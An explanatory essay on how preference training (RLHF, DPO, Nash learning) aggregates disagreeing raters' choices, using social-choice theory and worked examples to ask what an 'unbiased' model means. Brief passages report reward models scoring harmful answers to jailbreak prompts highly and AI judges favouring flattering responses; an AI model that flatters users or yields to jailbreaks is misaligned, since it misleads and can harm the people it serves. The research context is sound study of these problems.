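# What it could mean for a preference-trained language model to be unbiased

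## Preference training, disagreement and what "unbiased" needs to specify

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. After that stage, a model can continue a sentence but has no consistent way of answering questions. Developers give it one partly through preference training, in which they adjust the model using people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Those people disagree, sometimes about length or tone and sometimes about religion or politics, but developers use their judgements to train a single model. Critics may then call the model biased and its developer may call it unbiased while meaning different things by the word.

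### How preference training works

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers so that it learns to respond to requests. Next they collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response one score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. They use comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

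Suppose a rater compares two responses to someone who is panicking about giving a presentation tomorrow. One briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. The rater picks one, and the choice goes into the dataset.

The reward model turns many such choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model. This is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores, r₁ and r₂:

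P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between scores matter.

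What developers adjust in the last step is the policy, the model's probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Chasing the score alone works badly, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy under strong pressure drifts towards text that scores well and reads as nonsense. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by a weight λ. The policy then maximises

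average score − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an exact solution to this problem, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/λ). The smaller λ is, the more the reward outweighs the old probabilities. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring one ends up with 73% of the probability at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.25.

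Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that DPO starts from the same penalised objective and keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it still implicitly gives each response a single score. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and often have another AI model compare the responses. The balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest models is not public. Using an AI judge still leaves open whose preferences count, because somebody chose the judge and wrote its instructions.

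### When raters disagree

The three-step recipe took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT. Although the raters had done well in a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, they agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already acknowledged that its comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two texts were similar.

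Such figures may reflect noise, meaning that one response is better and raters sometimes make mistakes, but enough of them together will identify it. The Bradley-Terry equation fits this explanation because it assigns everyone the same underlying scores. The figures may instead reflect raters wanting different things. Pooled data cannot distinguish these explanations. If 60% of choices favour the first response, every rater may waver and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may firmly prefer it while 40% firmly prefer the other. A single reward model gives both cases the same scores. In the second case, the scores describe no actual rater, only what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical user".

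There is decent evidence that much of the disagreement between raters reflects more than careless mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as the response's length or technicality, or a prompt that left the task open. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and sensible people could disagree about which was better. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

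Most of those disputes concern style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about values. It reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four model-generated responses, three of which the researchers had curated to differ in values. On some prompts, one leaned towards religious and traditional values, one leaned towards secular values, and one balanced the two. If a user was struggling with a loss, for instance, one response might mention the support of faith and another the time that healing takes. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, with a substantial share clearly to either side. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each average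 rests on a modest number of choices. Comparison data is also limited because raters can only choose among the responses they are shown, and the models in the study rarely produced the traditional option unprompted.

Neither study had the same person judge the same thing twice. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) explains why this matters. The variance of a label is the variance between people plus the average variance within each person, and the two terms can't be separated with only one label per person and item.

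Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined cases where raters judged the same or equivalent content more than once. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of harm ratings stayed within 15 points of each other and 17% moved by more than 30. These inconsistencies did not cancel out, because the less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful. Dropping them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some raters are consistent but interpret the question differently from others, reading "helpful" as "informative" where others read it as "supportive".

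A recorded choice therefore doesn't always reflect a conviction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that disagreement is mostly random error when raters understand the question the same way, hold stable views and have an interface that captures them. These conditions may well hold when raters compare a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, with systematic and random variation in each. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the disagreement on contested questions is random error. The part that is real matters to the meaning of "unbiased" whatever its size, because more data will not remove it.

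### What a claim of bias has to name

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs from its target on average over many repetitions. Random scatter around the target is not bias. Whether an estimate is biased therefore depends on what it is meant to estimate. Gölz and colleagues recall an example from Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person votes for one option, with a probability equal to the value they place on it. The number of votes an option gets is then an unbiased estimator of its total value. If everyone values three options at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first gets about half the votes. That share is an unbiased estimate of the option's average value, but it badly underestimates the share of people who rank the option first, which is 100%.

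Claims about language models have the same structure but need more details. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system "aligned" means little without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. A claim of bias must specify a reference population, a unit and a target.

The reference population is the people whose preferences the model is compared with. It might be the raters, the model's users, the adults of one country or everyone the model affects. InstructGPT's raters were a selected group, and a model could match their preferences exactly but still differ greatly from the public. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of the human preferences in their survey. The same answers would have scored higher against a population of secular professionals.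 Another choice is whether to divide the population into subgroups, and which ones.

The unit is what one inspects, which can be a single response, the distribution of responses over many runs, or the response each user receives. If a model argues for one side of a dispute in half its runs and for the other side in the rest, every response is one-sided but the distribution is balanced. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which it matters which group receives which responses. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model meant to reproduce each group's choices instead picks A with probabilities of 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Overall, the model picks A half the time, as the people do, but its probability for each group is off by 0.6.

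The target is how the model's output should relate to people's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model could be tested on whether it covers the positions people hold, whether it can follow a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility, or whether its answers match the shares of public opinion, say 50%, 30% and 20%. It can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Liu and colleagues regard choosing the target, more than fitting a richer model, as the central statistical difficulty when raters disagree. Statistics alone cannot settle that choice, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to work in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, that treats combining preferences as a normative decision.

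Six targets cover most of what people mean by an unbiased model:

- Majority representation: the model gives the response that most people prefer to each alternative.
- Average satisfaction: the model's output has the highest possible value to people, taking the mean over all of them.
- Proportional representation: each view's share of the model's output matches its share of the population.
- Minority protection: no group's treatment falls below a set standard, however small the group.
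- Even-handedness: opposing viewpoints get equal treatment, whatever the number of people who hold them.
- Personalisation: each user gets an answer that suits that user's own preferences.

### A population of three groups

This example uses a small invented population to compute what each target requires. The population faces one prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. As in Gölz and colleagues' set-up, each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and everyone within a group has the same values.

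| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 34% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

A policy for this prompt is three probabilities that add up to one. Its value to a person is the average of that person's values, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives A half the time and C half the time, the policy is worth 0.25 to someone in Group 2.

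The table contains more information than raters provide in preference training. Raters report which of two answers they prefer, and enough of these reports can show that Group 2 ranks B first, C second and A last. That ranking doesn't show that C is worth exactly half as much to them as B. The table also puts everyone on one scale, so Group 1's 0.7 for B counts for more than Group 2's 0.5 for C. Some of the six targets require these numbers, while others require only the rankings.

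### What an impossibility theorem establishes

The case that no single model can meet all six targets at once rests partly on impossibility theorems. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule can satisfy a given list of conditions in every case.

A trivial impossibility theorem shows the logic of the famous ones. Suppose two people use the same chatbot, and we require that both receive the same answer and that each receives their favourite. If their favourites differ, no rule can meet both conditions, and better engineering or more data would not change this. The conflict is harder to see in the famous theorems because each condition looks harmless by itself.

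There is no conflict when the two people share a favourite, and data, not the theorem, must show how often that happens. The theorem also does not determine which condition to give up, or imply that all rules are equally bad, since one rule may fail rarely and mildly while another fails constantly. The result is a problem only for those who accept all its conditions. If the chatbot can answer the two people separately, the problem disappears, though others may take its place.

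The last point also applies to the real theorems. Lambert notes that, by well-known results in social choice theory, no single method of optimising for preferences can meet every fairness criterion. Lambert adds that some theorists resist these results by allowing comparisons of value between people, which the table above assumes are possible. Quantitative limits also depend on conditions. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies only one comparison, every training method must, for some populations, fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction by at least a certain factor. When each person supplies two or more comparisons, the proof covers only methods that meet an additional voting-theory condition.

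## What ordinary preference training represents by default

Developers can train a model on pooled comparisons without deciding which of the six targets to aim for, but the training still combines people's choices in a particular way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this as implicit voting, which happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences. Fitting the reward model turns many people's choices into one ranking of responses. The KL weight then determines how often the model produces the top-ranked responses.

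### How the reward model counts votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks responses by Borda score. An option's Borda score is the number of points it gets when each voter gives it one point for every option they rank below it. This is proportional to the sum of its vote shares in head-to-head contests with the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and raters who see every pair of responses equally often.

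*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best-fitting scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the sum of its recorded vote shares against all its opponents. At the best fit, its predicted vote shares must add up to the same total, because otherwise raising or lowering its fitted score would improve the fit. A response with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted total, because it is predicted to do better against every shared opponent and to get more than half the vote against the lower-scoring response. It must therefore also have a higher Borda score.

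In the three-group example, suppose everyone always picks the answer they value more. Each row gives an answer's share of the vote against the others:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score (per 100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 66% | 51% | 117 |
| B | 34% | – | 85% | 119 |
| C | 49% | 15% | – | 64 |

A is the favourite of 51% of people, so it beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B still has the highest Borda score, because Group 1 ranks B second and Group 2 ranks A last. The reward model therefore ranks B first.

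If C's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.74 for A and 0.77 for B. These scores imply that B would get 51% of the vote against A, but B actually gets 34%. The other two predictions are also off by 17 points. No set of scores can match all three votes. Matching A's 66% against B requires A to score 0.66 higher than B, and matching B's 85% against C requires B to score 1.73 higher than C. A would then score about 2.4 higher than C, which implies 92% of the vote, but A actually gets 51%.

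Larger majorities can also lose. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue is the first choice of 60%, but red wins with a Borda score of 7 to blue's 6. With three options, an option is guaranteed the highest Borda score only if more than two thirds of people rank it first. With ten options, it needs more than 90%.

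Putting B first is a mistake by the standard of majority representation, but it is correct by the standard of average value, which in the example is 0.70 for B, 0.54 for A and 0.52 for C. The reward model picks the response with the highest average value here partly by luck. If Group 1 valued B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, its ranking and the reward model would stay the same, but A would have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's ordering matches the ordering by average value when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover the ordering by average value from comparisons alone.

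The paper's example is an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. Because each comparison records which response a student prefers but not how strongly, the reward model gives the grant information a low score.

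Borda scoring also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If everyone in Group 1 pretended to rank B last, B would drop to 68 points and A would win with 117 to C's 115.

### Which comparisons the raters see

The result depends a good deal on even sampling. If raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare either of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by about 0.25. A also comes first if nobody compares A with C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this sensitivity to which comparisons the dataset contains a key limitation of RLHF.

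Sampling is rarely even in practice, because developers usually generate the responses with the starting model, so raters mostly see its common answers. If the starting model hardly ever gives answer C, most comparisons are between A and B, and A's 66% majority determines the result. Ordinary training can then come closer to majority rule than the Borda theorem suggests, though only among the answers that the starting model already tends to give. The source of the responses also affects average satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that the loss in satisfaction is small when the responses being compared match the starting model's outputs.

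Another objection to treating Borda as the default rule is that the theorem needs unrestricted reward functions, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out. If the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the reward model can't always follow the Borda rule.

Real reward models fall between these cases. In a common design, a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns the list into a score. Two responses with the same list must get the same score, even if people feel differently about them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the resulting error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and a more detailed list reduces it. The second comes from disagreements that no single score can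 reproduce, as with the three votes above, and a more detailed list tends to increase it by exposing more of these disagreements. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The Borda result is exact for a perfectly flexible reward model but approximate for the ones developers use.

### When each pair has only one rater

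Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can pass over a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually collect at most one label for each pair of responses, and they prove that the reward model then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

This doesn't contradict the Borda theorem, because the two results make different assumptions about the vote shares in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume so many labels that the recorded share for each pair equals the share in the population, such as 66% for A over B. If raters instead label every pair once, each recorded share is either 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins. A response that wins all its comparisons must then come first. Voting theorists call ranking by number of wins the Copeland rule.

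The majority in the new theorem is therefore a majority of the recorded labels, which here means one person's label for each pair. Suppose three people, chosen at random from the example population, each label one of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons 34% of the time (0.66 × 0.51), B wins both 29% of the time, and C wins both 7% of the time. In the remaining 30%, the labels form a cycle, with each answer winning once. The reward model matches the recorded labels whenever they have a winner, but that winner is the population's choice in only about a third of all cases.

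A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Thousands of prompts may raise the same question in different words, each with a single label from a different person. A reward model that treats those prompts alike in effect fits the population's vote shares again, and so reproduces the Borda ranking. How far real reward models pool labels this way has to be measured, since it doesn't follow from either theorem.

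For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. In the example, A would then win two contests, B one and C none, so A would come first. However, A's 51% against C would count as much as B's 85% against C. This makes the procedure better suited to majority representation but less suited to any target that depends on the size of each group.

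### How the KL weight turns support into output

A ranking doesn't determine how often the model will give each answer. Suppose there are only two responses, and a share w of people prefer the first. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward model reproduces this share, so the first response's reward minus the second's equals the logarithm of w/(1 − w). The paper presents this result as applying to any set of pairs. It holds for two responses, but it can fail when pairs overlap, as the three-answer example shows.

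Training multiplies each response's old probability by e^(score/λ) before rescaling, so the odds between the two responses become:

trained odds = starting odds × (w / (1 − w))^(1/λ)

If the starting model gives both responses equally often, the starting odds are 1 and the trained model gives the first response with these probabilities:

| Share who prefer the first response | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
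|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

At λ = 1 the output matches public support exactly, which is proportional representation. As λ shrinks, a response with a modest majority of support comes to make up nearly all of the output. With no penalty, the model always gives the response with the higher score. Kim and colleagues note that this is unstable, because moving a response's support from just under half to just over half switches the output completely from the other response to that one.

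Li and colleagues describe the reward model itself as majority voting, but a developer could still recover the minority's 40% share from its two scores. The minority's preference drops out of the output only at the next step, when training pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring response.

With three answers, the output shares don't match the population shares even at λ = 1. If the groups that favour A, B and C make up 51%, 34% and 15% of the population, and the starting model gives each answer equally often, the fitted scores lead to 40% A, 41% B and 19% C. At λ = 0.1, the output is 43% A and 57% B, and C almost disappears. At λ = 0.01, B rises to 94%, and A, the favourite of just over half the population, falls to about 6%.

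A developer's published λ is not enough to apply this formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so λ means little without the scale of the rewards. Developers may also stop training before the policy reaches the optimum, which leaves it closer to the starting model.

### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

The starting model rarely gives two responses equal probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response but the starting model gives it only 10% of the time. Under the formula, a strong penalty such as λ = 1 largely preserves the model's original leaning, so training raises the 10% to only 14%. With a weak penalty such as λ = 0.1, training raises it to 86%, which exaggerates the 60% majority.

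In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences, "preference collapse". They focus mainly on the starting model's leaning. At λ = 1, a response that starts at 1% probability and has 60% support ends up at only 1.5%, and a response that starts at zero stays there. This happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the starting model doesn't remove the problem.

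The correction removes the starting model from the objective by replacing the penalty for departing from it with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^score. When there are two responses, each one's probability equals the share of people who prefer it.

Applying the correction directly ruined the text. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and a bonus for variety encourages a model to produce them. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable and usually low when it reads naturally. For OPT-1.3B, a small language model, it was about 2,344 with the correction and about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. The researchers therefore limited the correction to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

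They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's split. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (about 29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (about 41%) for OPT-1.3B.

These improvements still left a large gap and came with side effects. In the Llama-2-7B comparison, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words). Entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The method also used the reward model's split as its target, so any errors in the reward model carried over.

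The gap is also hard to interpret as a loss of minority views. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting models' probabilities for two responses were usually close to 0% and 100%, and they suspect that length is a cause. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer. A short and a long response can therefore express the same opinion and have very different probabilities. To find out whether a view has disappeared, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

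### Who supplies the comparisons

The calculations so far treat the raters as a perfect sample of the population, but developers usually hire contractors for the job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors doesn't represent society's preferences. InstructGPT's screened raters are one example of such contractors.

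Small differences in recruitment can change the model's output. In the example, B's Borda score exceeds A's only if Group 2 makes up more than a third of the raters, and Group 2 is 34% of the population. If developers recruited 33% of their raters from Group 2 and 52% from Group 1, A would have 119 points and B 118. With a small enough λ, that shift of one percentage point would switch nearly all of the model's output from B to A.

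Broader recruitment, as in the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, brings in views that a narrow pool would miss. But a representative pool only determines whose preferences count, and developers still have to combine them. The grant information would score badly even with a perfect sample of the chatbot's users, because most of them would still be well off. Li and colleagues prove that pooling always fits a minority worse than the majority it disagrees with. If 60% of people firmly prefer one response and 40% the other, the pooled figure of 60% is 40 points from each majority member's preference (100%) and 60 points from each minority member's (0%).

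The raters' instructions also shape the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both. The combined model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed, so it averaged the two criteria. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%.

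The same paper proposes learning a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. With one version of this method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop was a sign that something the data didn't record was dividing the raters. With another version, ranking responses by the low end of their spread cut the rate at which harmful answers scored higher to 13.4%, though accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower than with the ordinary combined model. A wide spread can alert developers to a disagreement, but they still have to find out what it is about and decide how to treat it.

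### Preferences that the raters did not have

Even with a perfect pool of raters, a reward model could misrepresent their preferences, because it learns from limited data and can pick up on features that merely tend to accompany good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers used a language model to rewrite responses so that the feature became stronger, changing as little else as possible. They then rewrote each result without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. One answer about exercise said that it "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the jargon version used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority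 verdict with the scores of four reward models.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%. List formatting had the lowest rate, at around 15%, because people chose lists about as often as the reward models did. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each panel had only three people and another three might have chosen differently. Noise alone wouldn't explain why the reward models chose the jargon-filled and vague versions so much more often than people did.

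The reward models favoured flattering responses about as often as people did, although they disagreed with people on about 41% of individual pairs. However, chatbots that the researchers asked to act as judges picked the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore be adding a bias toward flattery that the raters did not have.

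The training data partly explains this. The researchers examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. These preferences may have innocent causes. For example, experts may use technical terms in answers that are also more accurate. A reward model can't easily separate the terms from the accuracy, so it may reward the terms themselves. Across the five features, the strength of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's.

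Policy training can then enlarge the error just as it enlarges a small majority. If the starting model produces a wordier and a shorter version of a response equally often, and the reward model favors the wordier version by the margin that 55% support would produce, training with λ = 0.1 makes the wordier version 88% of the output, even if no group in the population wanted it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the losing response exaggerated one feature. The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward model quality barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points over vagueness and 17.1 points over jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% over list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% over flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued either feature before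 the extra training, which pushed their preference for both below the human level. For four of the five features, the people who set that human level were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a recruitment platform's test for AI work.

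## The view that it should follow the majority or satisfy people most on average

In the three-group example, ordinary training favours B. This is a bias if the model should follow the majority, but not if it should satisfy people as much as possible on average. Supporters of both views want everyone to count equally, but they disagree about whether to count only people's choices or also how much each choice matters to them.

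### The case for the majority

Supporters of majority rule argue that it treats people equally, because each person's preference between two answers counts once. Nobody has to judge whose preference is stronger. The majority's answer also disappoints fewer people than the other answer would. When there are only two answers, nobody gains by misreporting their preference, since a false vote can only help the answer they like less.

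The mathematician Kenneth May turned this argument into a theorem in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). May considered rules that take everyone's votes on two options and declare either a winner or a tie. Simple majority rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible set of votes.
- It treats voters alike, so swapping two people's votes changes nothing.
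- It treats the options alike, so if everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse too.
- It responds to changes of mind. If an option is tied or ahead and one person moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof starts with equal numbers of people backing each option. If everyone reversed their vote, the result would have to reverse. But the totals would stay the same, and only the totals matter when voters count equally, so the result would also have to stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. One more vote for either option breaks the tie, and further votes for that option keep it ahead.

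Preference training can easily break the third condition. A large KL weight favours the answers the starting model already gives, much as requiring a two-thirds vote to change a club's rules favours the existing rules.

May's theorem also assumes that the rule must name a winner or declare a tie, whereas a language model can give different answers in different runs. A developer could have the model give the favourite answer of one person, picked at random each time. Like majority rule, this procedure treats all voters equally and both options equally, and each new supporter makes an answer more likely. The theorem therefore supports majority rule only for those who already want the model to settle on one answer.

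### Majorities among three or more answers

With more than two answers, the natural extension of majority rule is to give the Condorcet winner, if there is one. In the example, the Condorcet winner is A. Ordinary training misses it because the reward model ranks answers by Borda score.

The Condorcet winner has another advantage when language models write the candidate answers, because models often give the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the comparisons include two wordings of B, and half of people prefer each. A then has 183 Borda points per 100 people and each version of B has 169, so A overtakes B although nobody's preferences between A and B have changed. A is the Condorcet winner with or without the extra wording. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat this sensitivity to near-copies as a basic weakness of standard reward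 models. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If two people in every hundred moved from Group 1 to Group 3, C would beat A by 51% to 49%, A would still beat B by 66% to 34%, and B would beat C by 83% to 17%. Each answer would lose to one of the others, even though every person had a consistent ranking.

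Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) handles such cycles by comparing responses in pairs instead of giving each one a single score. Developers train a preference model to predict how often people would choose one response over another. Two policies then play a game in which each answers the same prompt, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. The language model plays against versions of itself until it approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Because the game is the same for both players, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival policy.

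Kim and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, this procedure implements a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, so Nash learning always gives A in the original example. In the cycle, it gives A 66% of the time, B 2% and C 32%. Against a policy that always gives B, for instance, it gains 32 points in the 66% of cases where it gives A and loses 66 points in the 32% where it gives C, so the gains and losses cancel.

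These percentages do not represent the population. After the move, 34% of people favour B most, yet B makes up 2% of the output. Even without a cycle, the answer that a bare majority prefers makes up all of the output, as also happens with two answers in ordinary training without a KL penalty.

With a KL penalty, Nash learning moves towards majority representation without fully achieving it. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the equilibrium in the original example is about 60% A, 25% B and 15% C.

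### The case for average satisfaction

The 66% who prefer A to B do so only slightly. If the model switches from A to B, each person in Group 1 loses 0.3 and each person in Group 3 loses 0.2, but each person in Group 2 gains 1.0. For every hundred people, the losses total 18.3 and the gains total 34. Supporters of average satisfaction think that a rule that ignores how strongly people prefer each option doesn't treat them equally in the way that matters, because it gives a weak preference the same influence as a strong one.

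The economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-Taking* (1953) gives a well-known defence of this view. It argues that a rational person choosing an arrangement for a society, with an equal chance of becoming each of its members, would choose the one with the highest average value. In the example, such a person would choose B. A mixture of answers can't satisfy people more on average than the best answer in it, so a policy that maximises average satisfaction always gives B.

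The table of values puts different people's satisfaction on a common scale, and one objection is that no measurement can do this. In the example, the choice of scale makes little difference. B's average stays above A's as long as Group 1 values B above about 0.39. If each group's values are rescaled so that its worst answer gets 0 and its best gets 1, B still has the highest average, at 0.595 against 0.54 for A and 0.32 for C. If the averages were closer, the choice of scale could change which answer comes first.

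Another objection is that an average doesn't show how satisfaction is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so this view gives no reason to prefer either, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first.

Average satisfaction is also hard to measure. Asking people how strongly they feel encourages them to exaggerate, but a developer who asks only which response they prefer doesn't learn how strong those preferences are.

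### How much satisfaction comparisons can secure

Gölz and colleagues measure how much satisfaction a method can lose because of those missing numbers. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average. In the example, always giving A achieves 0.54 out of a possible 0.697, a ratio of 1.29, but the ratio could be larger in another population.

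The size of the distortion depends on choice sharpness, β, which describes how reliably people pick the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues assume each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by β times the difference in value. At β = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, the person picks the response they value more 62% of the time.

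People sometimes choose against their own preference, and in pooled comparisons these choices are the only sign of how strongly people prefer an answer. In the example, A's share of the vote against B falls from 66% to 53% at β = 5, because people in Group 1, who only mildly prefer A, often pick B, while people in Group 2 almost never pick A. At β = 2, A's share falls to 46%, so B is the Condorcet winner and Nash learning gives the answer with the highest average value. The majority view and the average view recommend different answers in this example only if people's choices are fairly reliable.

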